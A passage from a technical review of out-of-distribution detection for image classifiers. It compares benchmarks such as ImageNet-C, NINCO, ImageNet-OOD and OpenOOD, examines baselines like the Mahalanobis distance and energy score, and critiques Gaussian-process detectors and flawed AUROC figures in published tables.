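| Online advertising records | A growing share of entries replaced at random | – |

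The corruptions include noise, blur, fog, snow and compression. They come from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), and the corrupted collections are known as ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. Ovadia and colleagues define shifted data as inputs whose true label is one of the training classes. The newsgroup test does not quite fit this definition, because its posts on ten other topics are a semantic shift.

The table gives the median and upper quartile of the expected calibration error across the corrupted versions for some of the methods. Temperature scaling divides a network's outputs by a constant chosen to make its confidence match its accuracy on held-out ID data. The last-layer methods treat only the final layer as uncertain.

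| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
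| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

The main finding was that uncertainty became less reliable as the shift grew, whatever the method, and that good calibration on clean images did not usually carry over to corrupted ones. Ensembles did best overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit. On MNIST, variational inference over all the weights did best, but it was hard to get to work on larger datasets.

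Ovadia and colleagues also tried a variational Gaussian process as the last layer on CIFAR-10, with 100 inducing points per class. It did no better than the other last-layer methods, which were worse than the plain network on shifted images and on SVHN. This is weak evidence against Gaussian processes in general. The kernel was the sum of an RBF and a linear kernel, so it did not have the plateau of the RBF kernel alone. The settings were chosen for the best validation accuracy and may not have given the best uncertainty estimates, and nothing in the design counteracted feature collapse.

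These results are now mainly of historical interest. They predate SNGP, which was better calibrated than an ensemble on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. The high opinion of ensembles has held up better than the low opinion of methods that need less computation. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still call ensembles the gold standard for uncertainty, but they also place DUE and DDU, which need only one network, in the top tier for OOD detection.

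### Lower confidence or rejection?

A corruption test of this kind mainly asks whether confidence falls as accuracy falls. Detection asks whether the system should reject an input.

Suppose a classifier trained on sharp photographs correctly labels a slightly blurred photograph of a dog. Under the first aim, it should keep that label and perhaps lower its confidence a little. But the photograph is OOD by a purely distributional definition, like the earlier cat in thick fog, so a perfect detector would reject it.

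An invented example shows how much the two aims can differ. Suppose the classifier's confidence is always either 0.99 or 0.59 and is perfectly calibrated, so the classifier is right on 99 per cent of the first group of images and 59 per cent of the second. Blur moves images from the first group to the second. The last column gives the AUROC for using low confidence to separate each set from the sharp photographs.

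| Photographs | Share with confidence 0.99 | Average confidence and accuracy | AUROC against sharp photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90% | 0.95 | 0.500 |
| Slightly blurred | 85% | 0.93 | 0.525 |
| Heavily blurred | 10% | 0.63 | 0.900 |

On the slightly blurred photographs, the classifier meets the first standard perfectly but does hardly better than chance by the second. It labels 93% of these photographs correctly, so a detector that rejected them all would discard many correct labels.

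Temperature scaling shows the same difference in real experiments. In the table from Ovadia and colleagues, it cut the median calibration error on CIFAR-10 from 0.127 to 0.049. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of OOD detectors, it raised the AUROC of the top class probability only from 0.880 to 0.881 on unseen classes similar to those of CIFAR-10. With two classes, it could not have changed the AUROC, because dividing the outputs by a constant doesn't change the ranking of the inputs.

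Detecting covariate shift is still useful. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* argues that a system should notice when it is running at night, since its accuracy is likely to drop even if every object is familiar. An operator may also want a warning that a lens is out of focus before the classifier starts to mislabel images, but the system doesn't necessarily need to reject each photograph.

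### Near and far classes

The usual tests of semantic shift take one labelled dataset as ID and another, with different classes, as OOD. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the OOD images are often SVHN house numbers or CIFAR-100 photographs, as in the tests of SNGP. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 images in both class and appearance, so a detector can succeed by detecting either difference. CIFAR-100 images differ from CIFAR-10 images mainly in class, because both datasets are subsets of the same collection.

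OpenOOD v1.5 calls such sets near OOD and far OOD, and reports a separate average for each group.

| ID set | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K, and OpenImage-O comes from a general photo collection. Zhang and colleagues grouped the OOD sets for CIFAR by content. They found grouping by content too ambiguous for ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, so they grouped those OOD sets by how hard they were for detectors. Near OOD is therefore harder than far OOD on ImageNet by definition, and the gap between them does not measure similarity of content.

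When datasets are grouped as near or far OOD by their content, far OOD is not always easier to detect. With the top class probability as the score, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.803 for near OOD and 0.778 for far OOD. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.880 for near and 0.907 for far. A person would find it easier to distinguish house numbers than apples from the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, but a detector relies on the network's features, which may not separate house numbers any better than apples.

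### When shifted images count as familiar

Whether an image is OOD depends on the classifier's task. SVHN is OOD for a classifier of animals and vehicles, but for a classifier of handwritten digits it contains the same classes in an unfamiliar style. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, therefore count SVHN as ID when the training data are MNIST digits. In their setting, a detector should accept shifted images of known classes and flag only new classes.

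For example, in one of their three benchmarks, a classifier learns to recognise COVID-19 from chest X-rays from a single image bank in Valencia. The shifted ID images come from two other sources, one of them a hospital in Hannover, and the near-OOD images are X-rays of bones and CT scans. A detector that flags every X-ray from Hannover correctly detects a change of source, but it is of little use to doctors there unless the classifier also fails on those images.

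OpenOOD v1.5 brought this setting to ImageNet by adding three collections to the ID images:

- 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, spread evenly over 15 kinds of corruption and 5 severities;
- ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of the ImageNet classes in other styles;
- ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set for the same 1,000 classes.

The OOD sets stayed the same. Near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 0.10 for most detectors, including the top class probability, which fell from 0.760 to 0.608. MOS, a detector that arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy, had the smallest drop, from 0.729 to 0.662. AugMix helped here too, raising the AUROC of the SHE detector from 0.612 to 0.697.

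Zhang and colleagues argue that flagging shifted ID images is undesirable because a person would not call a blurred dog a new kind of object, and because withholding an answer loses the benefit of a classifier that generalises to such images. But the classifier's accuracy on ID images also fell from 76 to 54 per cent once the shifted images were included. The benchmark penalises a detector for flagging the images the classifier gets wrong, even though a user would probably want them flagged.

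The variance of a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel is not well suited to the full-spectrum setting. If a blurred photograph of a dog and a sharp photograph of an unknown animal are equally far from a single training image in feature space, they have the same variance, so separating them requires features that are insensitive to blur.

### Known objects in OOD test sets

Tests on unseen classes assume that the OOD images show none of the classes the classifier was trained on. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked this assumption by looking at 400 random images from each of the common OOD datasets for ImageNet. Many of the images showed an object from one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

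They distinguish two causes. In the first, a class of the OOD set overlaps with an ImageNet class, as "hayfield" does with "hay". In the second, a known object happens to be in the picture. A photograph of the sky may include a plane, and images labelled "striped" often show a zebra.

The last two columns of the table are calculated for an ideal detector, which flags every image without a known object and treats the rest of the set exactly like ordinary ID images.

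| OOD set | Images with a known object | Ideal detector's AUROC | Ideal detector's FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 0.70 | 57% |
| Species | 57.0% | 0.72 | 54% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 0.79 | 40% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 0.87 | 24% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 0.98 | 5% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 0.99 | 2% |

Published detectors often score above this ideal. GP-Adapter, for example, scored an AUROC of 0.904 on Places, which supposedly shares no class with ImageNet. If Saito and colleagues used the usual subset of Places, and if about 60 per cent of its images contain a known object, GP-Adapter must have rated those images as less familiar than a random ImageNet photograph in at least 84 per cent of comparisons. The known objects may have been in the background, or the scenes may have been unusual for their class. In either case, part of the high score comes from flagging images that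 a perfect detector should accept.

An OOD test can favour the weaker of two classifiers if its images contain objects from the training classes. One OOD photograph shows a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges behind it. A vision transformer recognised the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, so its high confidence counted as an error. ResNet-50 missed the oranges and labelled the picture "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a successful detection.

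Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect by removing the images that contained known objects. On Species, the FPR95 improved by 25.6 per cent for the top class probability and by 33.2 per cent for the Mahalanobis distance, so the original set had understated the difference between the two. More than 85 per cent of one strong detector's supposed errors on Species were images that contained an ImageNet class.

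Their replacement is NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", which has 5,879 images from 64 classes. The researchers inspected every image themselves and left out any doubtful case. For example, they excluded Sumatran orangutans because the ImageNet label includes the word "orangutan", although the label's scientific name refers only to the Bornean species.

NINCO is clean but still difficult. The best detector in its evaluation, the Mahalanobis distance on a pretrained vision transformer, accepted 98 per cent of Galápagos fur seals as in-distribution, usually as sea lions, and 84 per cent of doughnuts, often as bagels. The seals can be told apart from sea lions, since a classifier trained on ImageNet-21K recognised 92 per cent of them as fur seals.

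The 64 classes are not a random sample of everything that could be photographed, and Bitterwolf and colleagues say no such sample is possible. They recommend reporting the error for each class as well as the average. OpenOOD v1.5 includes NINCO but averages its results with those from SSB-hard. If the images of known objects in SSB-hard score like ordinary ID images, even an ideal detector could reach a near-OOD AUROC of only about 0.90.

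### Reacting to the wrong kind of shift

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, address a different flaw. If the OOD photographs come from another source, a detector may react to the source instead of the new classes. (William Yang is not the Yang of the full-spectrum paper.) They therefore took their OOD images from ImageNet-21K, which has the same collection process as the 1,000 ID classes, and removed classes in several stages:

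1. They removed the ID classes, along with any broader or narrower class. "Frozen dessert" had to go because it includes ice cream.
2. They removed all living things, because the hierarchy handles them inconsistently. For instance, it does not connect "herbivore" with "cattle".
3. They removed classes that would be new in name but not for the classifier's purposes. If the only ID classes are dogs and vehicles, the classifier may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, and a cat is then arguably just another animal.
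4. They spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart by eye, which ruled out violas because they look like violins.

A final review took six hours and left 31,807 images from 637 classes. If one person looked at every image, they spent about two-thirds of a second on each and may well have missed some known objects in the background. NINCO had stricter checks, but its images come from many sources, and it is hard to avoid both flaws at once.

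They tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The first two columns of the table use ordinary ImageNet photographs as ID. The other columns use shifted images of known classes as ID and images from ImageNet-OOD as OOD.

| AUROC | ImageNet v. OpenImage-O | ImageNet v. ImageNet-OOD | Corrupted images v. ImageNet-OOD | Other styles v. ImageNet-OOD | Sketches v. ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
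| Top class probability | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.555 | 0.480 | 0.464 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.318 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.436 | 0.378 | 0.307 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.397 | 0.369 | 0.263 |

An AUROC of 0.263 means that the detector scored a sketch of a known class as more out-of-distribution than a photograph of an unseen class in about 74 per cent of comparisons. All four detectors respond more strongly to a change of style than to a new class, though the difference is smallest for the top class probability. ViM's advantage on OpenImage-O disappears on ImageNet-OOD, which suggests that something other than the new classes produced the advantage.

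The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances matter most here because they resemble the variance of a Gaussian process on features. Yang and colleagues did not test a Gaussian process, but one with an RBF kernel on the same features would probably make similar errors.

The sketches may differ more from the training images than the new classes do. To control for this, Yang and colleagues divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by the images' distance from the closest ImageNet image in the features of a separate network. At similar distances, ViM and two other recent detectors still detected ImageNet-R more easily. This is reasonable evidence that distance alone does not explain the difference, although it depends on the separate network's distances being comparable for changes of style and changes of class.

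They also ran the detectors on five networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so their scores should not separate in-distribution from OOD images, and the AUROC should be 0.5. It was 0.5 for ImageNet-OOD, but heavily blurred images scored as OOD, and noisy ones scored as more in-distribution than ordinary photographs. Some scores therefore depend on simple image statistics before any training.

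Flagging a sketch as OOD may be right when the goal is to avoid wrong labels, but it is unhelpful when the goal is to collect examples of new classes. When Yang and colleagues counted every misclassified image as OOD and only correctly classified ones as ID, the top class probability's AUROC on sketches rose from 0.464 to 0.768.

### Benchmarks since 2024

Newer benchmarks are designed to vary semantic and covariate shift separately. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* splits an image's features into a semantic and a covariate part and measures each part's distance to the nearest ID image. It sorts ImageNet-21K into eight levels of each shift, which gives 64 test sets. This avoids a sharp line between ID and OOD, but the accuracy of the levels depends on how well the method splits the features.

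*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) criticizes the full-spectrum setting for shifting the ID images without controlling how the OOD images differ from them. Its ImageNet-FS-X benchmark applies the same covariate shift to both sets, so they differ only in their classes.

*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) applies a similar idea to a stream of images in which conditions such as the weather change over time. These changes affect known and unknown objects together, as they would in front of a real camera. Detectors that rely on the training distribution fell to an AUROC of about 0.5. The paper's method, which adapts to each incoming batch, improved on existing ones by at least 0.09. A Gaussian process fitted once to the training data also relies on the training distribution, so it could plausibly fail in the same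 way, but the result does not establish this.

NINCO and ImageNet-OOD have both come into wider use, for example in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). There is still no agreement on corrupted and restyled images:

- *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) follows the full-spectrum setting and counts them as ID.
- *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) likewise counts known classes from ObjectNet, a differently photographed collection of objects, as shifted ID.
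- *TASTE* (2026) treats CIFAR-10-C, with 19 kinds of corruption, as a shift to detect.
- *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) does the same with ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R.

Giving higher scores to ImageNet-R images therefore improves a detector's result in the last of these papers but worsens it under the full-spectrum rules. The two results are not comparable, even though they use the same images.

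### What each test can show

| Test set | Kind of shift | What success shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded corruption, scored by calibration | Covariate | Confidence falls roughly in step with accuracy | That the score can find unseen classes |
| Corrupted images counted as OOD | Covariate | The detector notices a change in image quality | That the labels it rejects are wrong |
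| CIFAR-10 v. SVHN | Semantic and covariate | The detector flags images that differ in both class and appearance | Which of the two differences it reacts to |
| CIFAR-10 v. CIFAR-100 | Mostly semantic | It can flag new classes from the same source | That it tolerates blur, or works on larger images |
| Places, Species or SSB-hard, uncleaned | Semantic, with many known objects | Little, unless someone removes the known objects | That a higher AUROC means a better detector |
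| NINCO | Semantic, from varied sources | It flags new classes, including some that closely resemble known ones | How it would do on classes outside the 64 |
| ImageNet-OOD | Almost purely semantic | It reacts to new classes of object, not to a new source | That it can flag unknown animals and plants |
| Full-spectrum OpenOOD | Covariate in ID, semantic in OOD | It flags new classes while accepting shifted images of known ones | That the labels of the accepted images are correct |
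| ImageNet-FS-X | The same covariate shift in ID and OOD, semantic in OOD | It separates classes when both sides have changed in the same way | That it notices the change of conditions itself |

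## Choosing baselines and comparing detectors fairly

An AUROC of 0.90 may be good or poor, depending on what other detectors score on the same images. A baseline is an existing detector that researchers use for comparison. Papers on Gaussian processes usually take their baselines from a short list of methods published between 2016 and 2022.

### Baselines that use the network's outputs

Suppose a network computes one number for each class, f₁ to f_K, before the softmax turns these numbers (the logits) into probabilities. Several baselines need nothing else:

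- The top class probability, from 2016, uses the negative of the largest probability as the detection score.
- The maximum logit uses the negative of the largest logit.
- ODIN, from 2017, divides the logits by a constant T before the softmax and shifts the pixels slightly.
- The energy score, from 2020, is −ln(exp f₁ + … + exp f_K).

ODIN's constant is usually large, for example 1,000. The exponentials in the softmax are then almost linear, and the top probability is approximately

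$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1+\frac{f_{\max}-\bar f}{T}\right)$$

where f̄ is the average logit. Apart from the shift in the pixels, ODIN therefore ranks images by the gap between the largest logit and the average one.

The earlier example had ten classes, with one logit of 5 and nine of 0. Adding 5 to every logit leaves ODIN's gap at 4.5 but lowers the energy from −5.06 to −10.06. Energy and the maximum logit therefore depend on the size of the logits, as SNGP's Dempster–Shafer metric does.

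If K is the number of classes and E is the energy of SNGP's latent means, SNGP's Dempster-Shafer uncertainty metric equals K / (K + e⁻ᴱ). The metric rises whenever E rises, so it ranks all inputs in the same order as the energy score and has the same AUROC. Comparing SNGP with this metric to a plain network with the top class probability therefore changes both the network and the score. The comparison should also include the plain network with the energy score.

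### Baselines that use distances between features

The Mahalanobis detector, from 2018, fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class. The classes have different means μ_k but share one covariance matrix Σ. The score for a feature vector z is its squared distance from the nearest class:

$$MD(z) = \min_k\,(z-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k)$$

The relative Mahalanobis distance, from 2021, subtracts MD₀(z), the distance from z to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features regardless of class. This removes variation unrelated to class. For example, suppose two equally common classes have means (−3, 0) and (3, 0) and variance 1 in both directions. The single Gaussian then has variance 10 in the first direction and 1 in the second.

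| Feature vector | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), the centre of a class | 0 | −0.9 |
| (0, 0), halfway between the classes | 9 | 9 |
| (3, 50), far away in the second direction | 2,500 | −0.9 |

If there were 767 directions like the second one, they would add about 767, give or take 39, to the ordinary distance of every familiar image, so the halfway point's extra 9 would be hard to notice. Subtraction cancels these contributions, so the relative distance can detect inputs that fall between classes. But it also cancels the 2,500 in the last row, even though that input is far from the training data.

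The two distances cancel exactly except along directions in which the class means differ, because the covariance of the single Gaussian equals Σ plus the spread of the class means. With K classes, there are at most K − 1 such directions.

The nearest-neighbour detector, from 2022, scales every feature vector to length 1 and scores an input by its distance to the k-th closest training example. It makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. When k is above 1, a single odd training image cannot make nearby inputs look familiar, as it can when the score is the variance of a Gaussian process.

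Ensembles average the probabilities of several separately trained networks and usually score inputs by the entropy or the top probability of the average. A detector can isolate the disagreement between the networks by using the variance of their predictions or the mutual information.

### Rankings

The table gives the AUROC in OpenOOD v1.5 for some of these baselines and two newer methods. The networks are ResNet-18 for CIFAR and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. ASH removes most of an image's activations in a late layer and adjusts the rest.

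| Detector | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top class probability (2016) | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| ODIN (2017) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis (2018) | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Energy (2020) | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Relative Mahalanobis (2021) | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
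| Nearest neighbours (2022) | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ViM (2022) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| ASH (2022) | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

No method is best on every benchmark. ASH leads on ImageNet but is the worst of the eight on CIFAR-10. The top class probability is the oldest method here, yet it comes within 0.02 of the best on unseen ImageNet classes that are hard to detect, and it tied with ViM on ImageNet-OOD. It does worse on far OOD images, so using it as the only baseline there would make a new method look better than it is.

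The Mahalanobis distance performs poorly in this table largely because of the networks used. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) shows the same contrast between networks with CIFAR-100 classifiers. A small residual network gave OOD images low Mahalanobis distances, while a pretrained vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 gave them high ones. The best detector in the NINCO evaluation also combined this distance with a pretrained vision transformer.

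*Mahalanobis++* made the Mahalanobis distance more reliable in 2025 by normalising the length of the feature vectors. It tested 44 networks and reports consistent improvements over the original distance and better results than other recent detectors. Comparisons of a Gaussian process on features with the Mahalanobis distance should now include this version, which needs one extra line of code.

Old methods also do well in Saito and colleagues' 2026 ImageNet results. ODIN has an average AUROC of 0.888 over their four OOD sets, ahead of ViM (0.882) and nearest neighbours (0.873), which were both published five years later. The top class probability averages only 0.806. CLIPN, which adds a text encoder trained on negative descriptions such as "a photo with no dog", reaches 0.931, better than GP-Adapter alone (0.921) but slightly worse than GP-Adapter with LoCoOp (0.936). Saito and colleagues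 copied the figures for all five baselines from earlier papers, so small differences could come from the training or the test images.

### Did GPP have strong enough competitors?

Wang and colleagues compare GPP with four baselines: the top class probability, the Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and 100 resampled linear probes. To justify this choice, they cite an appendix of *Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a large study of reliability in pretrained networks. They say the Mahalanobis distance and the entropy of ensembles did best there, ahead of the newer relative Mahalanobis distance.

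The appendix compares five scores on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, using 14 fine-tuned networks or ensembles. In all 14 cases, the Mahalanobis distance ranks first and the relative distance beats entropy. For the large ensemble, the AUROC is 0.987 for the Mahalanobis distance, 0.976 for the relative distance and 0.961 for entropy.

The linear probes also differ from the entropy method. Their score is the variance of the predicted probabilities, which measures disagreement. If all 100 probes return a probability of 0.5, the variance is zero but the entropy of their average is at its maximum.

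One of the appendix's other baselines, the maximum logit, seems to have been computed incorrectly. For the ensembles and several other models, ten rows in all, it has exactly the same AUROC as the top class probability, both on CIFAR and on ImageNet against Places. This would happen if the software took logarithms of the final probabilities and treated them as logits, because a logarithm does not change the ranking. *Plex* recommends entropy for ensembles when the Mahalanobis distance is too slow, but the maximum logit may never have been properly tested on them.

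A different table in the same paper is closer to GPP's situation, because it uses frozen features:

| AUROC on frozen features | CIFAR-10 v. SVHN | CIFAR-100 v. SVHN | CIFAR-10 v. CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 v. CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, large network | 0.717 | 0.586 | 0.716 | 0.690 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, large network | 0.967 | 0.875 | 0.890 | 0.821 |
| Mahalanobis, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 0.895 | 0.956 | 0.864 | 0.902 |
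| Relative Mahalanobis, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 0.957 | 0.932 | 0.919 | 0.915 |

The order reverses here, with the relative distance beating the ordinary distance in 15 of 16 comparisons across four versions of the network and four pairs of datasets. *Plex* concludes that the ordinary distance does not work well for most of its pretrained models. This evidence suggests that Wang and colleagues left out the stronger of the two distances.

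Even so, the omission probably made little difference to GPP's results. Its ImageNet tasks have only two classes, such as dogs and snakes, so the relative distance can use just one direction of the 2,048-dimensional feature space. The relative distance will miss noise images if they differ from the photographs mainly in the other directions. The networks in *Plex* had 10 or 100 classes and tens of thousands of training images, and the OOD images were real photographs, so neither of the paper's tables can show which baseline is strongest on noise with a handful of observations.

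Adding more logit-based baselines would not have helped. A regularised linear probe with two classes has logits z/2 and −z/2 for some number z, so the energy, maximum logit, entropy and top class probability depend only on |z| and rank the images in the same order. ODIN without its pixel shift also gives this ranking.

The ensemble of probes was at a disadvantage with very few observations because each probe was trained on a random resample drawn with replacement. With one dog and one snake, half of all such resamples contain only one class, and with two of each, one in eight does. A probe trained on a single class can't learn how the two classes differ. Resampling dogs and snakes separately would avoid this, but with one example of each, all the probes would be identical. GPP's prior gives it a real advantage in this case.

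The choice of baselines was therefore reasonable for 2023, although the argument for it was weak. The comparison also left out the regularised Mahalanobis distance on normalised features and the contrast rule, two competing methods described earlier that need little compute.

### A Gaussian process that imitates a network

*Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection with Gaussian Processes*, a preprint from December 2024 by Chen and colleagues, compares its detector with several of these baselines. The detector uses Gaussian processes to imitate (emulate) a trained network, in five steps:

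1. Take the 32 features that a middle layer of the network computes for each training image.
2. For each class, fit a Gaussian process regression that predicts the network's logit for that class from these features. Use only images of that class, an RBF kernel with a separate length-scale for each feature, and a prior mean of zero.
3. Keep some ID images aside for validation. For each of them, compute the mean μ and variance σ² that the Gaussian process of its class predicts.
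4. For a new image, find the class that the network predicts and compute the mean μ′ and variance σ′² from that class's Gaussian process. The detection score is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between this prediction and those for the validation images of the class:

$$KL = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma'^2}+\frac{\sigma'^2+(\mu'-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{1}{2}$$

5. Flag the image if its score is above a threshold that accepts, say, 95 per cent of the validation images.

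The method needs no OOD images for training and works with most existing networks. Far from the training features, the mean returns to zero and the variance rises, so the divergence should be large.

For example, suppose a validation image has a mean of 10 and a variance of 1. A new image with a mean of 9.5 and the same variance has a divergence of 0.125. One with a mean of 0 and a variance of 25 has a divergence of 60.4. The difference in means accounts for 50 of the 60.4, so detecting well with the score would not show that the variance is useful.

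The divergence also grows when the variance is unusually small. If the new image is almost a copy of a training image, with a mean of 10 and a variance of 0.000001, the divergence is 6.4. The score therefore ranks it as less familiar than the ordinary image with a mean of 9.5. A score that counted only variances above the usual range would avoid this.

The formula in the preprint lacks the first factor of ½, so it can give a negative result, which is impossible for a Kullback–Leibler divergence. For example, it gives −0.19 when the means are equal and the new variance is twice the validation variance.

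Chen and colleagues also state a theorem that cannot be right as printed. According to the theorem, the detector flags every image beyond a certain distance from the training features. In their formula, this distance shrinks as the threshold rises, so a high enough threshold would flag every image. But the score of a distant image approaches a finite value, so a high enough threshold would flag no distant images.

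### The AUROC figures in the emulator's tables

Chen and colleagues test the emulator on MNIST digits and on ImageNet photographs. They report the share of ID images accepted (TPR), the share of OOD images flagged (TNR) and the AUROC. With digits as ID and clothing from Fashion-MNIST as OOD, the table gives the following for two thresholds:

| ID accepted (TPR) | OOD flagged (TNR) | Printed AUROC | Mean of TPR and TNR |
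|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9036 | 0.8286 | 0.8661 | 0.8661 |
| 0.9546 | 0.7556 | 0.8551 | 0.8551 |

A real AUROC covers all thresholds, so it cannot change with the threshold. The reported AUROC is the mean of TPR and TNR at one threshold. The two values match up to rounding for all the MNIST results and for ImageNet against textures, and to within 0.003 for the other ImageNet results. Standard software returns this mean when given the final yes-or-no decisions instead of the scores.

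The mistake probably makes the emulator look worse than it is. Given the two thresholds in the table, the true AUROC on clothing must be between 0.79 and 0.98. The energy baseline's figures do not follow the same pattern and look like ordinary AUROCs, so the comparison is between two different quantities.

The ImageNet results have another problem. The last column of the table reverses the energy score by subtracting its AUROC from 1.

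| OOD set | Emulator, as printed | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Energy, as printed | Energy, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 0.6815 | 0.8017 | 0.9003 | 0.0935 | 0.9065 |
| iSUN | 0.6446 | 0.8163 | 0.9295 | 0.0794 | 0.9206 |
| LSUN, cropped | 0.7296 | 0.8100 | 0.9743 | 0.0492 | 0.9508 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.6584 | 0.8296 | 0.9334 | 0.0679 | 0.9321 |
| Places | 0.6271 | 0.7602 | 0.6455 | 0.0922 | 0.9078 |
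| SVHN | 0.5631 | 0.6889 | 0.9383 | 0.0182 | 0.9818 |

An AUROC of 0.09 means that the score separates the two sets very well but in the wrong direction. The most likely explanation is a missing minus sign. On MNIST, the energy results are in the right direction, at 0.82 to 1.00, while ODIN's are between 0.04 and 0.25. A network could also give OOD images consistently larger logits, in which case the low figures would be genuine. The tables alone don't show which explanation is correct, but researchers who get such a result should check their code before they claim to have beaten the baseline.

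All of this is arithmetic on the published tables, not a new experiment. It applies to the 2024 preprint, which Saito and colleagues still cite in 2026. A later version might correct the figures.

It is fairer to compare the share of OOD images flagged, because every method accepted about 95 per cent of ID images. The best evidence for the method comes from clothing, where the emulator flagged 75.6 per cent, compared with 61.1 for energy, 50.9 for VOS (which trains on artificial OOD features) and 34.2 for the Mahalanobis distance. On ImageNet, ODIN flagged more than the emulator on all six OOD sets, for example 49.6 per cent of textures against 41.7, although Chen and colleagues call the two comparable.

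### Tuning on OOD images

The baselines in this comparison did not all have the same information. ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector have settings that users normally tune on OOD images. To avoid using such images, Chen and colleagues averaged the results over many settings. This is harsh on both detectors because the average includes bad settings that nobody would choose on purpose. A fixed default would be fairer. On ImageNet, by contrast, they say the Mahalanobis detector used OOD labels to set its threshold, which gave it an advantage over the emulator.

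On three of the four MNIST tests, the Mahalanobis detector has an AUROC of exactly 0.5000 and flags no OOD images. A detector that gave every image the same score would get this result. The result looks like a numerical failure and is weak evidence about the method itself.

Tuning on the test images can also produce an apparent improvement by chance. Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally good settings, and chance moves each measured AUROC by about 0.014. If these errors are independent, the best of the 20 will look about 0.026 better than it is. A baseline run only at its default setting doesn't get this advantage. GP-Adapter's ImageNet tests are large enough to keep this effect small, but its settings may still suit those four OOD sets better than others.

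OpenOOD sets aside separate OOD images for tuning, which reduces the risk of fitting a detector's settings to the test data. If a detector is meant to work without OOD data, its designers have to choose its settings using only ID images and should fix them before the first test.

### Unequal features

Replacing the network can change the AUROC more than replacing the detector. In the table of frozen features from *Plex*, changing the pretraining data raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 0.690 to 0.902. The relative distance gained less, from 0.821 to 0.915. A paper that tested its new detector on a better network than the old detector could report a large improvement that came entirely from the network.

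Saito and colleagues ran GP-Adapter and MCM on two versions of CLIP. With the vision transformer, the average AUROC was 0.921 for GP-Adapter and 0.908 for MCM. With ResNet-50, the averages were 0.896 and 0.890. Switching from the vision transformer to ResNet-50 lowered GP-Adapter's average by 0.025, almost twice its lead over MCM on the vision transformer. The paper's figures for ODIN, ViM and nearest neighbours come from fine-tuned models, while GP-Adapter leaves CLIP frozen, so comparing them with GP-Adapter's compares whole systems and not just detection scores.

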